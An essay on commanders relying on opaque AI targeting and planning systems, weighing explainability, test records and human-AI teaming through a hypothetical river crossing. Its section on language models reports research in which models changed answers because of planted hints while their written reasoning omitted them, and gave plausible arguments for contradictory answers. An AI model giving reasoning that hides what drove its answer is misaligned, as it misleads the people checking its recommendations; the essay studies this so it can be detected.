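Boothby, in his article for the Lieber Institute, grants that people make mistakes too, but he thinks others can identify a human error, understand it, forgive it and learn from it. When an AI makes a mistake, it may be impossible to find out promptly, or at all, what went wrong, so an army may neither learn from the mistake nor assign responsibility for it. Investigators of the Minab strike interviewed service members who took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They could ask an analyst to recall what happened, but a classifier has no such memory.

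People's memories can be wrong, though. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, members of its crew said the aircraft had been descending towards them. The ship's recorded data showed it had been climbing. Without that record, the crew's honest testimony would have led investigators to the wrong lesson.

Software can be easier to investigate than people in one respect. If the army saved the exact version of the program and all its inputs, engineers could rerun the colonel's case without the heat source, without the fog or with a different roof, and see when the label changed. Nobody can put a tired analyst back into the same evening and change one detail. These experiments wouldn't reveal the full mechanism, but they could show that the program mislabels stoves in fog, which other brigades need to know.

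If the army kept no records, or if an update had replaced the program, investigators would have nothing to reconstruct. Human Rights Watch lists classified information, trade secrets and missing documentation among the causes of opacity, as well as technical causes. An army could keep the missing documentation without any progress in explaining neural networks, and it could give cleared investigators access to most of the secrets.

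The Pentagon seems to have changed some practices since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Zee News cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions have already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors they missed. Some staff trusted the old version to catch outdated intelligence, and they may trust the new one even more.

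### When refusing is the irresponsible choice

The colonel has had to answer for following the software, but she could also have refused. H. W. Meerveld and colleagues argued in 2023 that not using AI in the military can itself be irresponsible. They thought the ethical debate had focused too much on autonomous weapons. They argued that AI could help at every step of military planning, and that anyone judging it should consider the weaknesses of human planners as well as the machine's.

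The barn figures show why this charge is serious. If the army shells 1,000 buildings, it can expect about 50 mistakes with the software and 200 with its analysts. A general who bans the software because nobody can explain it would be choosing about 150 more mistaken attacks. It is hard to see why commanders should answer for the 50 but not for the 150. The ban changes only how the general selects the 1,000 buildings he attacks, so it isn't merely a failure to prevent harm, which people tend to blame less than causing harm.

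Minab may be an example of the harm from using too little AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They thought AI would have been unlikely to miss the changes, since a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Nobody has published a test showing that the tools available in February would have caught the changes. In the later accounts, however, staff had an AI system and expected too much of it. Minab therefore supports using software for checks it has passed tests on, but is weak evidence for using more AI in general.

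Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards, including requirements for reliability and explainability. If AI makes fewer mistakes, more civilians would die during that moratorium. But according to the briefing, armies don't know whether it does, because they are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them. Refusing to use the software is reasonable where that is true, but much harder to defend once a fair trial has shown that it protects civilians better in the conditions where it would be used.

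The colonel could also hold her fire, an option the comparison leaves out. She can refuse the software's label without shelling whatever her analysts choose. Holding fire would spare the villagers, but more of her soldiers might die, and she would have to answer for that as well.

The people who buy and test equipment can run trials, so Meerveld and colleagues' charge applies more strongly to them than to a colonel with a few minutes to decide. An official who refuses a promising system for lack of evidence, and then never orders the tests that would provide it, is responsible for that lack.

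## What an explanation would add before the decision

The colonel can answer for following a black box without knowing how it works, as long as she can show why she relied on it. An explanation has a more practical use before the decision, when it might help her notice that the system is wrong about this particular crossing. She has two hours to choose a plan and can spare perhaps ten minutes to question its recommendation of the centre. How much she learns depends on the kind of explanation she gets.

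### Ten minutes at the river

| What the colonel receives | Example | What she can check in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | The network's structure and weights | Nothing useful |
| The inputs that weighed most | The state of the northern bridge | Whether the input is correct and up to date |
| Reasons in military terms | "The enemy reserve can't reach the centre before dawn" | Whether the claim is true and favours the centre |
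| The underlying evidence | A photograph of the high ground, with no guns in sight | How old it is, and whether anything else confirms it |
| A statement of when the system fails | Poor test results near villages | Whether today's case is one of those |

If the bridge is at the top of the list of inputs, the colonel might call to ask what data the system used about it. She might learn that the data include an old report calling the bridge beyond repair, from before her engineers inspected it. Her staff could correct the entry and rerun the program, which might then rank the north first.

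She can check a reason stated in military terms by calculation. Suppose the reason is that the reserve cannot arrive before dawn, which is six hours away. If the reserve is 40 kilometres away and drives at 15 kilometres an hour in the dark, the trip takes about 2 hours 40 minutes. Even if it needs two hours to get moving, it will arrive in under five hours, so the stated reason is false. The centre may still be the best route, since the ranking may depend on something else, but she has one less argument for it.

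She may learn more from the evidence than from the reason drawn from it. For example, the photograph may be 30 hours old, and the enemy could have moved guns onto the hill since it was taken. If she has a drone in the air nearby, she can send it to check.

The statement of when the system fails takes a minute to read. In tests near villages, the system's plans did worse than the staff's, and the central road runs past a village. The statement isn't strictly an explanation of the recommendation, and nobody needs to see inside the network to write it. It would still do more than anything else in the table to discourage her from choosing the central road. But it covers only the failures that testers have found.

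### Wood's case for explaining less

Wood thinks soldiers can do without knowing why a weapon works, and argues that explanations mainly benefit the people who design and repair these systems. An engineer who learns why a classifier mistook a bulldozer for a tank can change its training. Wood doubts that an explanation will help a soldier much in deciding whether to rely on the next output.

If a weapon operates unsupervised, no one can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the result, which would make it too long to use. If someone does supervise the system, an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out subtle factors, perhaps including the one about to cause a mistake. A full explanation may take too long to read and require training in computer science.

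Explanations could also make people overconfident. An officer who has seen a system do well may treat its explanations as justifications and stop examining them. Armies might assume that anyone who has trained on one explainable system can operate another. They might also treat explainability as a "check box" and deploy a system without anyone who knows how it tends to behave. Wood points out that engineers could probably have made the combat system aboard the *Vincennes* explainable, but he blames the shooting down of the Iranian airliner on poor teamwork between the crew and the system and among the units involved, which explanations of the software wouldn't have fixed.

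These are predictions about how soldiers and armies will behave, and Wood supports them mostly with reasoning and examples. He wants engineers to have as many explanations as possible, but he worries that armies will work on explaining systems when that effort would be better spent on training people to work with them.

### The dog handler

Wood's model for that training is the handler of a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with one for months can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six ways that his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, including one for when Buddy thinks there might be food and another for when he knows there is. A stranger would struggle to do the same with a written guide. The guide might describe one sniff as faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist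 could explain dogs in general better than the handler and still be worse at predicting what the handler's dog will do.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the comparison to propose how armies should work with opaque AI. Handlers would join while engineers were still training a system, learn what data went into it and try to trick it. They would go with it on operations, help to repair it afterwards, and answer for the decision to let it act. Wood also says the comparison fails in places, because a dog's mistakes come from things like fear and affect one dog, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Soldiers might also become too attached to their machines, as when one bomb-disposal soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

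In a footnote, Wood concedes that explanations could help a handler who already knows a system well, though they might also dull the handler's instincts. He thinks only experiments with real teams can settle which effect is larger.

Familiarity is a better guide to some systems than to others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only where events follow regular patterns that people can learn from feedback. A dog handler gets feedback within seconds, many times a day, and so does an analyst who tries out a vehicle classifier on a training range. The colonel may make only one real river crossing in her career. She could practise with her planning system on hundreds of simulated crossings, but that would teach her only how its plans perform in the simulator.

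Unlike a dog, software can also change overnight. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a system more accurate but its users' decisions worse, because the system now makes mistakes where users have learned to trust it. Familiarity with a system also offers little protection against an enemy who looks for unnoticed weaknesses, such as the one that the ring attack exploited in KataGo.

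### Judgment as something that runs out

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue for leaving a black box switched off unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. They treat a commander's judgment as a limited resource that decisions use up and rest restores. In their example, a commander can cope with the threats she faces now, but expects that a second front or sabotage behind her lines would overload her. If simpler software and her subordinates can't take on the extra work, she might let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles so that she can keep her attention for harder decisions.

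On this view, explanations help a commander decide what limits to set on a system, but she still needs the judgment to use them. Wood and Rebera also think that someone who barely understands a system should normally not deploy it, a stricter standard than relying on its test record alone.

The colonel has three plans to compare and two hours to do it, so she isn't overloaded. By Wood and Rebera's default, she should use the system only if it improves the decision, and London would say that depends on the system's record. Wood and Rebera's approach also relies on commanders to notice when their own judgment is getting worse, which tired people are bad at. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks got steadily worse at tests of attention but felt only slightly sleepy. A fixed rule about hours of sleep might protect a brigade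 better than its commander's own view of how she is coping.

### Opening the box

Roy Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, who run the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, want armed forces to understand much more about the AI systems they buy. Meerveld had earlier argued that refusing to use AI can be irresponsible, but in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) warn against buying it too quickly. They complain that companies able to build advanced systems either don't make them transparent or keep their methods secret to stay ahead of competitors. They suggest contracts that keep a product closed to the market but let trusted government partners audit it. Armed forces would also need enough experts of their own to understand the audit's findings.

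An auditor might find that a planner assumes a small change in the inputs produces a small change in the outcome. Lindelauf and Meerveld give this example from some of the mathematical methods that researchers use in mission planning, and warn that changes in military operations may be abrupt. Suppose the brigade's lorries can drive through water up to a metre deep. If the river at the southern ford rises from 95 centimetres to 105, the route goes from slow to impossible, but a planner that makes this assumption might rate it only slightly worse. Tests with the water at 60 and 80 centimetres wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer who knew about the assumption could look for such thresholds before the brigade deployed.

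Wood could accept all of this, because the engineer does the work months before the battle. It is harder to say what the colonel herself needs. Lindelauf and Meerveld treat the level and type of explanation a commander can understand and use as a question for research. They also grant that explanations of object detection, which picks out things like vehicles in images, often get worse when the data change. *From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project on object detection in defence, likewise acknowledges that explanations have so far made only a limited practical contribution to trustworthy AI. Explanations may therefore be least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when a commander most wants them.

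Some developers want explanations because they hope machines will find tactics that nobody has thought of. JED (2025), a trade magazine about electronic warfare, describes a project called RELAX, which aims to explain programs that learn by trial and error. Its developer, Druce, says that a new tactic is "kind of hard to trust" if nobody understands the reasoning. The centre is such a tactic, since the staff ranked it last. But a good plan can be hard to explain at first, and requiring an acceptable reason for every move would have ruled out AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol.

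### The husky and the flute

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it is a mistake to explain black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high. A common kind of explanation colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked sensible, but the map for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Such maps tend to pick out edges whatever the label, so they show which parts of the picture mattered but not how the network used them.

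Anyone who saw only the first map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog. Rudin complains that researchers often show only the explanation for the correct label. An officer can partly protect herself by asking for the explanation for another label. If software labels a barn a command post and highlights the roof, she should also ask for the map for "hay store". The same test works for plans. If the distance to the enemy's reserve is the top input for the northern, southern and central plans, the list of inputs gives her no reason to prefer the central one.

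Rudin adds that an explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

### Would a readable planner be worse?

Rudin's alternative is to build interpretable models, and she calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about equally well. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discard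 false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing algorithms did.

She also criticises a chart from DARPA's programme on explainable AI that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on any data. After working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found an important decision that required a complete black box.

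Her evidence is strongest for information that fits in a table with meaningful columns. Some of the colonel's information is like that, including the width of the roads, the weight the bridge can bear and the range of the guns. But choosing a plan also means thinking through moves and countermoves, and three rules about river crossings are unlikely to be enough for that.

Board games provide mixed evidence about planning. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by combining an enormous search with readable rules for judging positions, which people had largely written by hand. But the chess program Stockfish became considerably stronger in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. In Go, programs with neural networks overtook the best professionals, whom programs with hand-written rules had never come close to matching.

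Deep Blue wasn't interpretable in the strict sense either, because nobody could follow its search through some 200 million positions a second. But a chess program can print the line of play it predicts, and a player can go through it move by move. A military planning system could similarly list what it predicts the enemy will do at each stage of the crossing. The staff could then look for a better enemy reply without understanding the network.

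An army can find out whether a readable planner would perform worse by building one and testing it. If the readable planner won 68 of the colonel's 100 simulated battles and the black box won 71, chance could easily explain the gap. The army should then probably choose the readable planner, because its officers can find and correct its mistakes. If the gap were 20 battles, the army would have to weigh those easier corrections against the black box's better record.

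### Explanations that let people check the answer

Many experiments have tested whether explanations improve decisions, with confusing results. Fok and Weld (2023) try to make sense of them in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets her verify the answer.

One paper tabulates 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI's answers and explanations. People and AI together did better than either did alone in eight cases, but not in the other 21. In five of the eight, the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer. In the other three, the team also did better when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

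One of the successes involved mazes. Finding a way out of a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. A person can then accept the paths that work and spend her time solving the mazes where the AI failed, so together they can do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

Fok and Weld then imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is nearest. They expect that drawing only the path to the chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the other two might be nearer, but that drawing the shortest path to all three would. They didn't test this, but the maze is very close to the colonel's problem. A detailed account of why the centre would work wouldn't help her much to judge whether it is better than the north. She needs the same details for all three crossings, including how long each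 would take, how long her troops would be under fire and how many villagers would be at risk.

Even then, she could verify only part of the answer. She could see whether a path crosses a wall, but not what the enemy would do when her first vehicles reached the water. The five successes came from mazes, quiz questions and multiple-choice tests, which have right answers. Fok and Weld also already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so their theory needs tests on new cases.

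Later evidence mostly supports them. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and adding explanations made no clear difference. The radiologists who did better with highlighted chest X-rays are an exception, but the theory would predict this because they could check each highlighted area themselves.

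*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), many of them were reluctant to follow the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations made them less reluctant and more thoughtful about its recommendations.

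This is a useful correction to the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests, though people in an experiment don't face the workload of a real campaign. Being less reluctant to accept a recommendation is an improvement only when the system is right. To find out whether explanations help, an army would have to count the correct and incorrect decisions soldiers make with and without them.

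### Evidence instead of a recommendation

If people need to compare all the options, software could help without recommending one. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision-support tools to be more like Prudence. He thinks this suits important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, which describes the colonel's choice fairly well.

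Miller reports that over 100 people at a talk preferred Prudence and only three preferred Bluster. But people's preferences can be a poor guide to what helps them. He also cites experiments in which making people think harder, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, slightly reduced their tendency to accept wrong advice, even though participants liked those methods least.

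Hiding the recommendation also wastes the system's advantage if its first choice succeeds more often than the staff's. The colonel would do better to have both the ranking and the evidence on all three routes.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested another way to help people without explaining the software. Volunteers recruited online decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first studied the satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed flight path. The first group made better judgments and were better at spotting the conditions in which the recommender failed. But the second group never received the background information, so the advantage may have come from knowing more about the situation. The colonel's staff already know a good deal about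 their own situation because they have planned three crossings.

### Fluent reasons from language models

A planning system built on a language model could always give the colonel reasons, and write a page of them in good military prose within seconds. Many of these models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

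In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both did so less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation does not show that it is faithful.

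The colonel's files could easily contain a hint, such as an email in which her divisional commander says he likes the centre. A model might rank the centre first because of that email, then write an explanation that discusses only terrain.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. In the 2025 results, the rate of this unfaithful reasoning ranged from 13 percent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning. The 0.04 percent is compatible with the 25 percent from Chen's team, which measured how often a model disclosed an influence known to be there rather than how often it contradicted itself on ordinary questions.

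Written reasoning is more dependable when a model can't reach the answer without it. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints so complicated that models couldn't use them without working through them, and found that the models nearly always showed that work. So the colonel has more reason to rely on a written calculation of march times than on a model's account of why it prefers one route overall. Developers have since released newer models, so an army should repeat these tests on the one it plans to use.

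Her staff can run a rough version in ten minutes. They can delete the email and ask again, or change the order in which the three plans appear. They can also ask in one session why the centre is better than the north, and in another why the north is better. If the model produces equally good arguments for both, those arguments are no reason to choose either.

Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether someone can check the answer. If the model's stated reason is that the central road is hidden from the enemy's observation post, and a map confirms it, that favours the centre whether or not it influenced the ranking. But checking a stated reason tests only that reason, so the colonel could still miss false radio signals that produced the ranking.

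### Commanders are opaque too

Molly Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and an army reservist, objects that people expect machines to give reasons that humans can't give either. In *I, Black Box* (2019), she describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. None of them mentioned the words when explaining their choice, and they instead said things like "my mom uses Tide". In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice, but the researcher sometimes showed them the face they had rejected. They noticed only a quarter of the switches, and those who missed them readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

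Soldiers also give explanations that assume what needs to be checked. Before the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed about 40 civilians, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people in it were hostile. That sounded like a reason, but it assumed that they had the right building.

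Kovite concludes that armies should develop explainable AI because it might one day report its reasons more accurately than people do. The measurements of language models make that look less likely for such systems, at least for now, because a model that follows a hint but gives other reasons for its answer behaves much like the students who chose Tide.

Kovite's objection works against anyone who would reject a system only because it can't report what produced its output, since that standard would rule out the colonel's staff too. London makes a similar point about doctors. But the staff have some advantages that don't depend on perfect self-knowledge. The colonel can ask her chief planner what worries him about the north, and he may remember a farmer who told him that the road floods. She also has a lifetime's experience of the mistakes tired or stubborn people make. Kovite herself notes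 that people can identify what influenced them when it was noticeable and they find its influence plausible, and guns on a hill would meet both conditions.

People's reasons can also be useful even when they aren't the real cause of a decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved more than five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. He also admitted to a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite suspects was the real cause. If so, his explanation was unfaithful, but anyone could still have checked his claim about the radar with the radar stations.

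The colonel can hold her staff and the system to the same standard by asking each for its track record in similar cases and for claims she can check. The staff rank the centre last because they expect artillery on the high ground. If nobody has seen any guns there, and the staff are relying on a report older than the system's photograph, she should doubt their ranking at least as much as the machine's.

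## Choosing to follow, check, change or reject the recommendation

The colonel still has to pick a crossing. Her planning system ranks the centre first without an explanation, while her staff rank it last and prefer the north. She can follow the system, check its recommendation first, change the plan or reject it. She could work through the choice in this order:

1. Identify the kind of recommendation.
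2. Look up how the system and the staff did in tests of that kind.
3. Estimate the chance that the tests don't apply today.
4. Compare what success would gain and failure would cost under each plan.
5. Use the time left for a check that could change the decision.
6. Decide.
7. Write down why.

She should first rule out any plan she couldn't lawfully carry out. If the central route would cause excessive harm to the villagers, she should reject it however likely it is to succeed.

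### Whether the record applies today

The ranking is a prescription, so the relevant record is how often brigades succeeded when they followed the system's plans and when they followed a staff's. Suppose new trials have given her better figures than the simulator's 71 and 58. The system's plan succeeds 75 percent of the time in conditions like the tested ones and 40 percent of the time in other conditions. The staff's plan succeeds 60 percent of the time in both. These figures are invented, like all the others about her choice.

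A commander comparing a system with her staff needs a staff figure that comes from people like them, working in ordinary conditions. Stressed planners scored 48 percent in an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense described, and almost any system would look good next to that.

Let q be the chance that today's conditions fall outside the tested ones. The system's plan then succeeds with probability

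0.75 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.75 − 0.35q

This is higher than the staff's 0.60 as long as q is below 0.15/0.35, or about 43 percent. If the colonel cared only about getting across, she could follow the system even if she thought there was a one-in-three chance that the tests didn't cover a day like this. A commander who drops the system as soon as anything looks unfamiliar is too cautious.

The threshold depends heavily on the system's 40 percent success rate outside the tested conditions, the figure testers are least likely to have. If that rate were only 20 percent, the threshold would fall to about 27 percent. The staff may also do worse in untested conditions. If their success rate fell to 50 percent there while the system's fell to 40, she could follow the system until q reached 60 percent.

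Nobody can calculate q for a single day, but the colonel can get a usable estimate in a few minutes. She could give five officers the list of tested conditions and have each write down an estimate before they discuss it. If they write 20, 25, 30, 35 and 60 percent, four of the five are below the threshold, so she can do without a more precise figure. She still needs to ask the officer who wrote 60 what he knows. She should also raise her estimate if the enemy has had a chance to study the system, because the enemy can then make an unusual day look ordinary.

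C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College would probably find this too crude. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), he argues that past performance is not enough to evaluate systems that work with probabilities and are often opaque. He proposes asking whether a system fits its environment well enough to support sound judgment. Estimating q is a rough way to do this. But a judgment about fit doesn't show whether the system is better than the staff, so the colonel also needs the test record.

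### What failure would cost

The calculation so far treats all failures as equally bad. If the northern bridge gives way, most of the brigade will still be safe on its own bank, but if the attack in the centre fails, several hundred vehicles may be stuck on a narrow road under fire.

Suppose the colonel counts a successful crossing as worth 1, a failure in the centre as costing 2, and a failure in the north as costing 0.5. Even if she were certain that the tests applied today, the expected values would be:

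- Centre: 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25
- North: 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40

The central plan is therefore the worse choice, even though it is more likely to succeed. It would have to succeed 80 percent of the time to match the northern plan.

*Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), a paper from the Washington policy institute Brookings, distinguishes prediction, defined as the ability to infer missing data, from judgment, or specifying payoffs. It argues that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable. In the colonel's case, testers can check the 75 percent, because it is a prediction, but not the cost of 2, which is a judgment.

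If she doubts that 2 is the right number, she can work out where her choice would change. The centre becomes the better plan if the loss from a failure there is less than 1.4 times the gain from a successful crossing, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.40. She therefore only has to decide whether the loss would be clearly greater than that. If she thinks it is somewhere between 1.8 and 3, she should choose the north over the system's plan.

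A commander can apply her own values to a recommendation only if she knows its chance of success and its likely losses separately. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design that would compare plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. It would also show the phase of the operation in which each plan gains or loses its advantage.

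### Checks and changes

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. To estimate a check's value, suppose first that a failure would be equally bad on either route, so that only the chance of success matters. The colonel puts q at 30 percent, only because there may be guns on the high ground, which the tests didn't cover. If she follows the system without checking, her chance of success is 64.5 percent.

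If a drone could show for certain whether the guns were there, she would take the centre when the hill was clear and the north when it wasn't. Her chance of success would be 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 70.5 percent, a gain of six points. With a real, imperfect drone that spots the guns 80 percent of the time and reports guns on an empty hill 10 percent of the time, her chance would be about 68 percent. If waiting for the drone would let enemy reinforcements arrive and lower her chance of success by more than four points, she should go without it.

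Once the unequal harm from failure is counted, however, the north is better than the system's plan even if the hill is clear. Sending the drone would then waste time unless she could also improve the central plan. She might send one battalion across first and keep the rest out of artillery range until the far bank was secure. Suppose this slower plan succeeds 72 percent of the time in tested conditions, and a failure counts as a loss of only 1. Its value is 0.72 − 0.28 × 1 = 0.44, which is higher than the north's 0.40.

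Nobody has tested the changed plan, so the 72 percent isn't part of the system's record. Her staff can run the plan through the simulator, but they would need thousands of runs to tell 72 percent from 70, which would only equal the north. The plan would also do worse if there were guns on the hill. If it too lost 35 percentage points in untested conditions, it would beat the north only if she were more than about 94 percent sure that the tests applied.

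The drone could now affect the choice. Suppose it flies over the hill and sees nothing. It misses guns one time in five, so there is still about a 9 percent chance that the guns are there. The changed plan then has a value of about 0.38, compared with 0.40 for the north.

A difference of 0.02 means very little when the figures are partly guesses. Wood and Rebera's default is to leave an opaque system aside unless it clearly improves the outcome, which is a sensible way to settle a case this close. The colonel therefore goes north, rejecting a recommendation with the better test record without needing to know how the system produced it.

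### When two advisers disagree

The calculation left out her staff's disagreement with the system. Commanders often take such disagreement as a reason to side with their own people, but when two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is usually more likely to be right.

Suppose a classifier and a team of analysts each judge whether 100 vehicles are tanks. The classifier gets 90 right and the analysts get 80 right.

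| | Analysts right | Analysts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 74 | 16 |
| Classifier wrong | 6 | 4 |

They disagree about 22 vehicles, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. The classifier is right in 16 of the 22, or 73 percent.

Let a be the share of cases the classifier gets right, b the share the analysts get right, and c the share both get right. The classifier alone is right in a − c of the cases and the analysts alone in b − c. So if a is larger than b, the classifier is right in more of the disagreements than the analysts are, whatever c is. If the classifier is 90 percent accurate and the analysts are 80 percent accurate, the classifier must be right in at least two-thirds of the disagreements.

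An officer who accepts the classifier's answer only when her analysts agree with it will always end up with the analysts' answer. She will be right about 80 vehicles, the same number as without the classifier.

With three crossings to choose from, both advisers can be wrong. When they disagree, the more accurate one is still right more often than the other, but it may be right less than half the time.

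A classifier that is more accurate overall can also be less accurate than the analysts in one kind of disagreement. Suppose that in 9 of the 22 disagreements the classifier says "tank" and the analysts say "lorry", and the analysts are right in 5 of those. In the other 13 the classifier says "lorry", and it is right in 12. The classifier is then right more often than the analysts overall, but less often when following it would mean shooting at a vehicle they think is a lorry. Testers should therefore report each kind of disagreement separately.

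Even without such a weakness, disagreement from the analysts should lower the commander's confidence in the classifier's recommendation. The classifier is right 90 percent of the time overall, 95 percent when the analysts agree with it and 73 percent when they don't. It may be more accurate than the analysts and still not be reliable enough to justify an attack without further checking.

### The broken leg

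An important exception arises when someone knows a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema that night. If a doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include.

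An officer has a broken-leg case, in this sense, when she knows something important that the system doesn't. How strong that fact must be to justify overruling the system depends on the system's record. When the classifier and the analysts disagree, the classifier is right 16 times for every 6 times the analysts are, or about 2.7 to 1. To reverse those odds, the fact has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to turn up when the analysts are right as when the classifier is right. Seeing soldiers inflate the "tank" with a pump easily meets that standard. An analyst's remark that the vehicle looks odd probably doesn't. If he says so in half the disagreements where he is right and a third of those where he is wrong, the ratio is only 1.5.

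The colonel's staff put the centre last because they expect artillery on the high ground. Whether that justifies overriding the system depends on whether the system took the artillery into account. If it had the same reports and allowed for the guns, the staff are only weighing the same evidence differently, and the system's record gives her more reason to trust its judgement than theirs. If the system has no way to represent artillery, its ranking of the centre deserves very little weight. She can find out by asking the operator, which might take a minute. If the program accepts the missing fact as an input, her staff can enter it and run the ranking again.

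In a 1989 review, Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so they overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared clinicians with formulas across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though an interview seems like a good way to find exceptions that justify overriding a formula. London adds that professionals routinely overestimate how well they perform such tasks.

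The same problem occurs in hiring. In a 2018 study of 15 firms that used a test to recommend job applicants, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who more often overrode the recommendations hired workers who left sooner.

Although none of this research involved an enemy trying to make the formula fail, it gives a commander good reason to ask for a specific fact before she overrides a system with a better record.

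### What people do with a machine's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was roughly 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = 0.23). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

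In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI outscored about 70 percent of those without it. But in the comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone.

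Giving an officer a good system will probably improve her decisions, but if the system is better than she is, giving her the final say may lose part of its advantage. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the loss a little, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. It also comes from only 171 comparisons. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

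Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. Improvement over people alone was also larger when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work and giving explanations may not have caused these differences, since the studies differed in many other ways. An army could still divide the work by deciding beforehand which cases go to the system and which to the staff, so that a tired officer doesn't have to decide each time whether to trust the machine.

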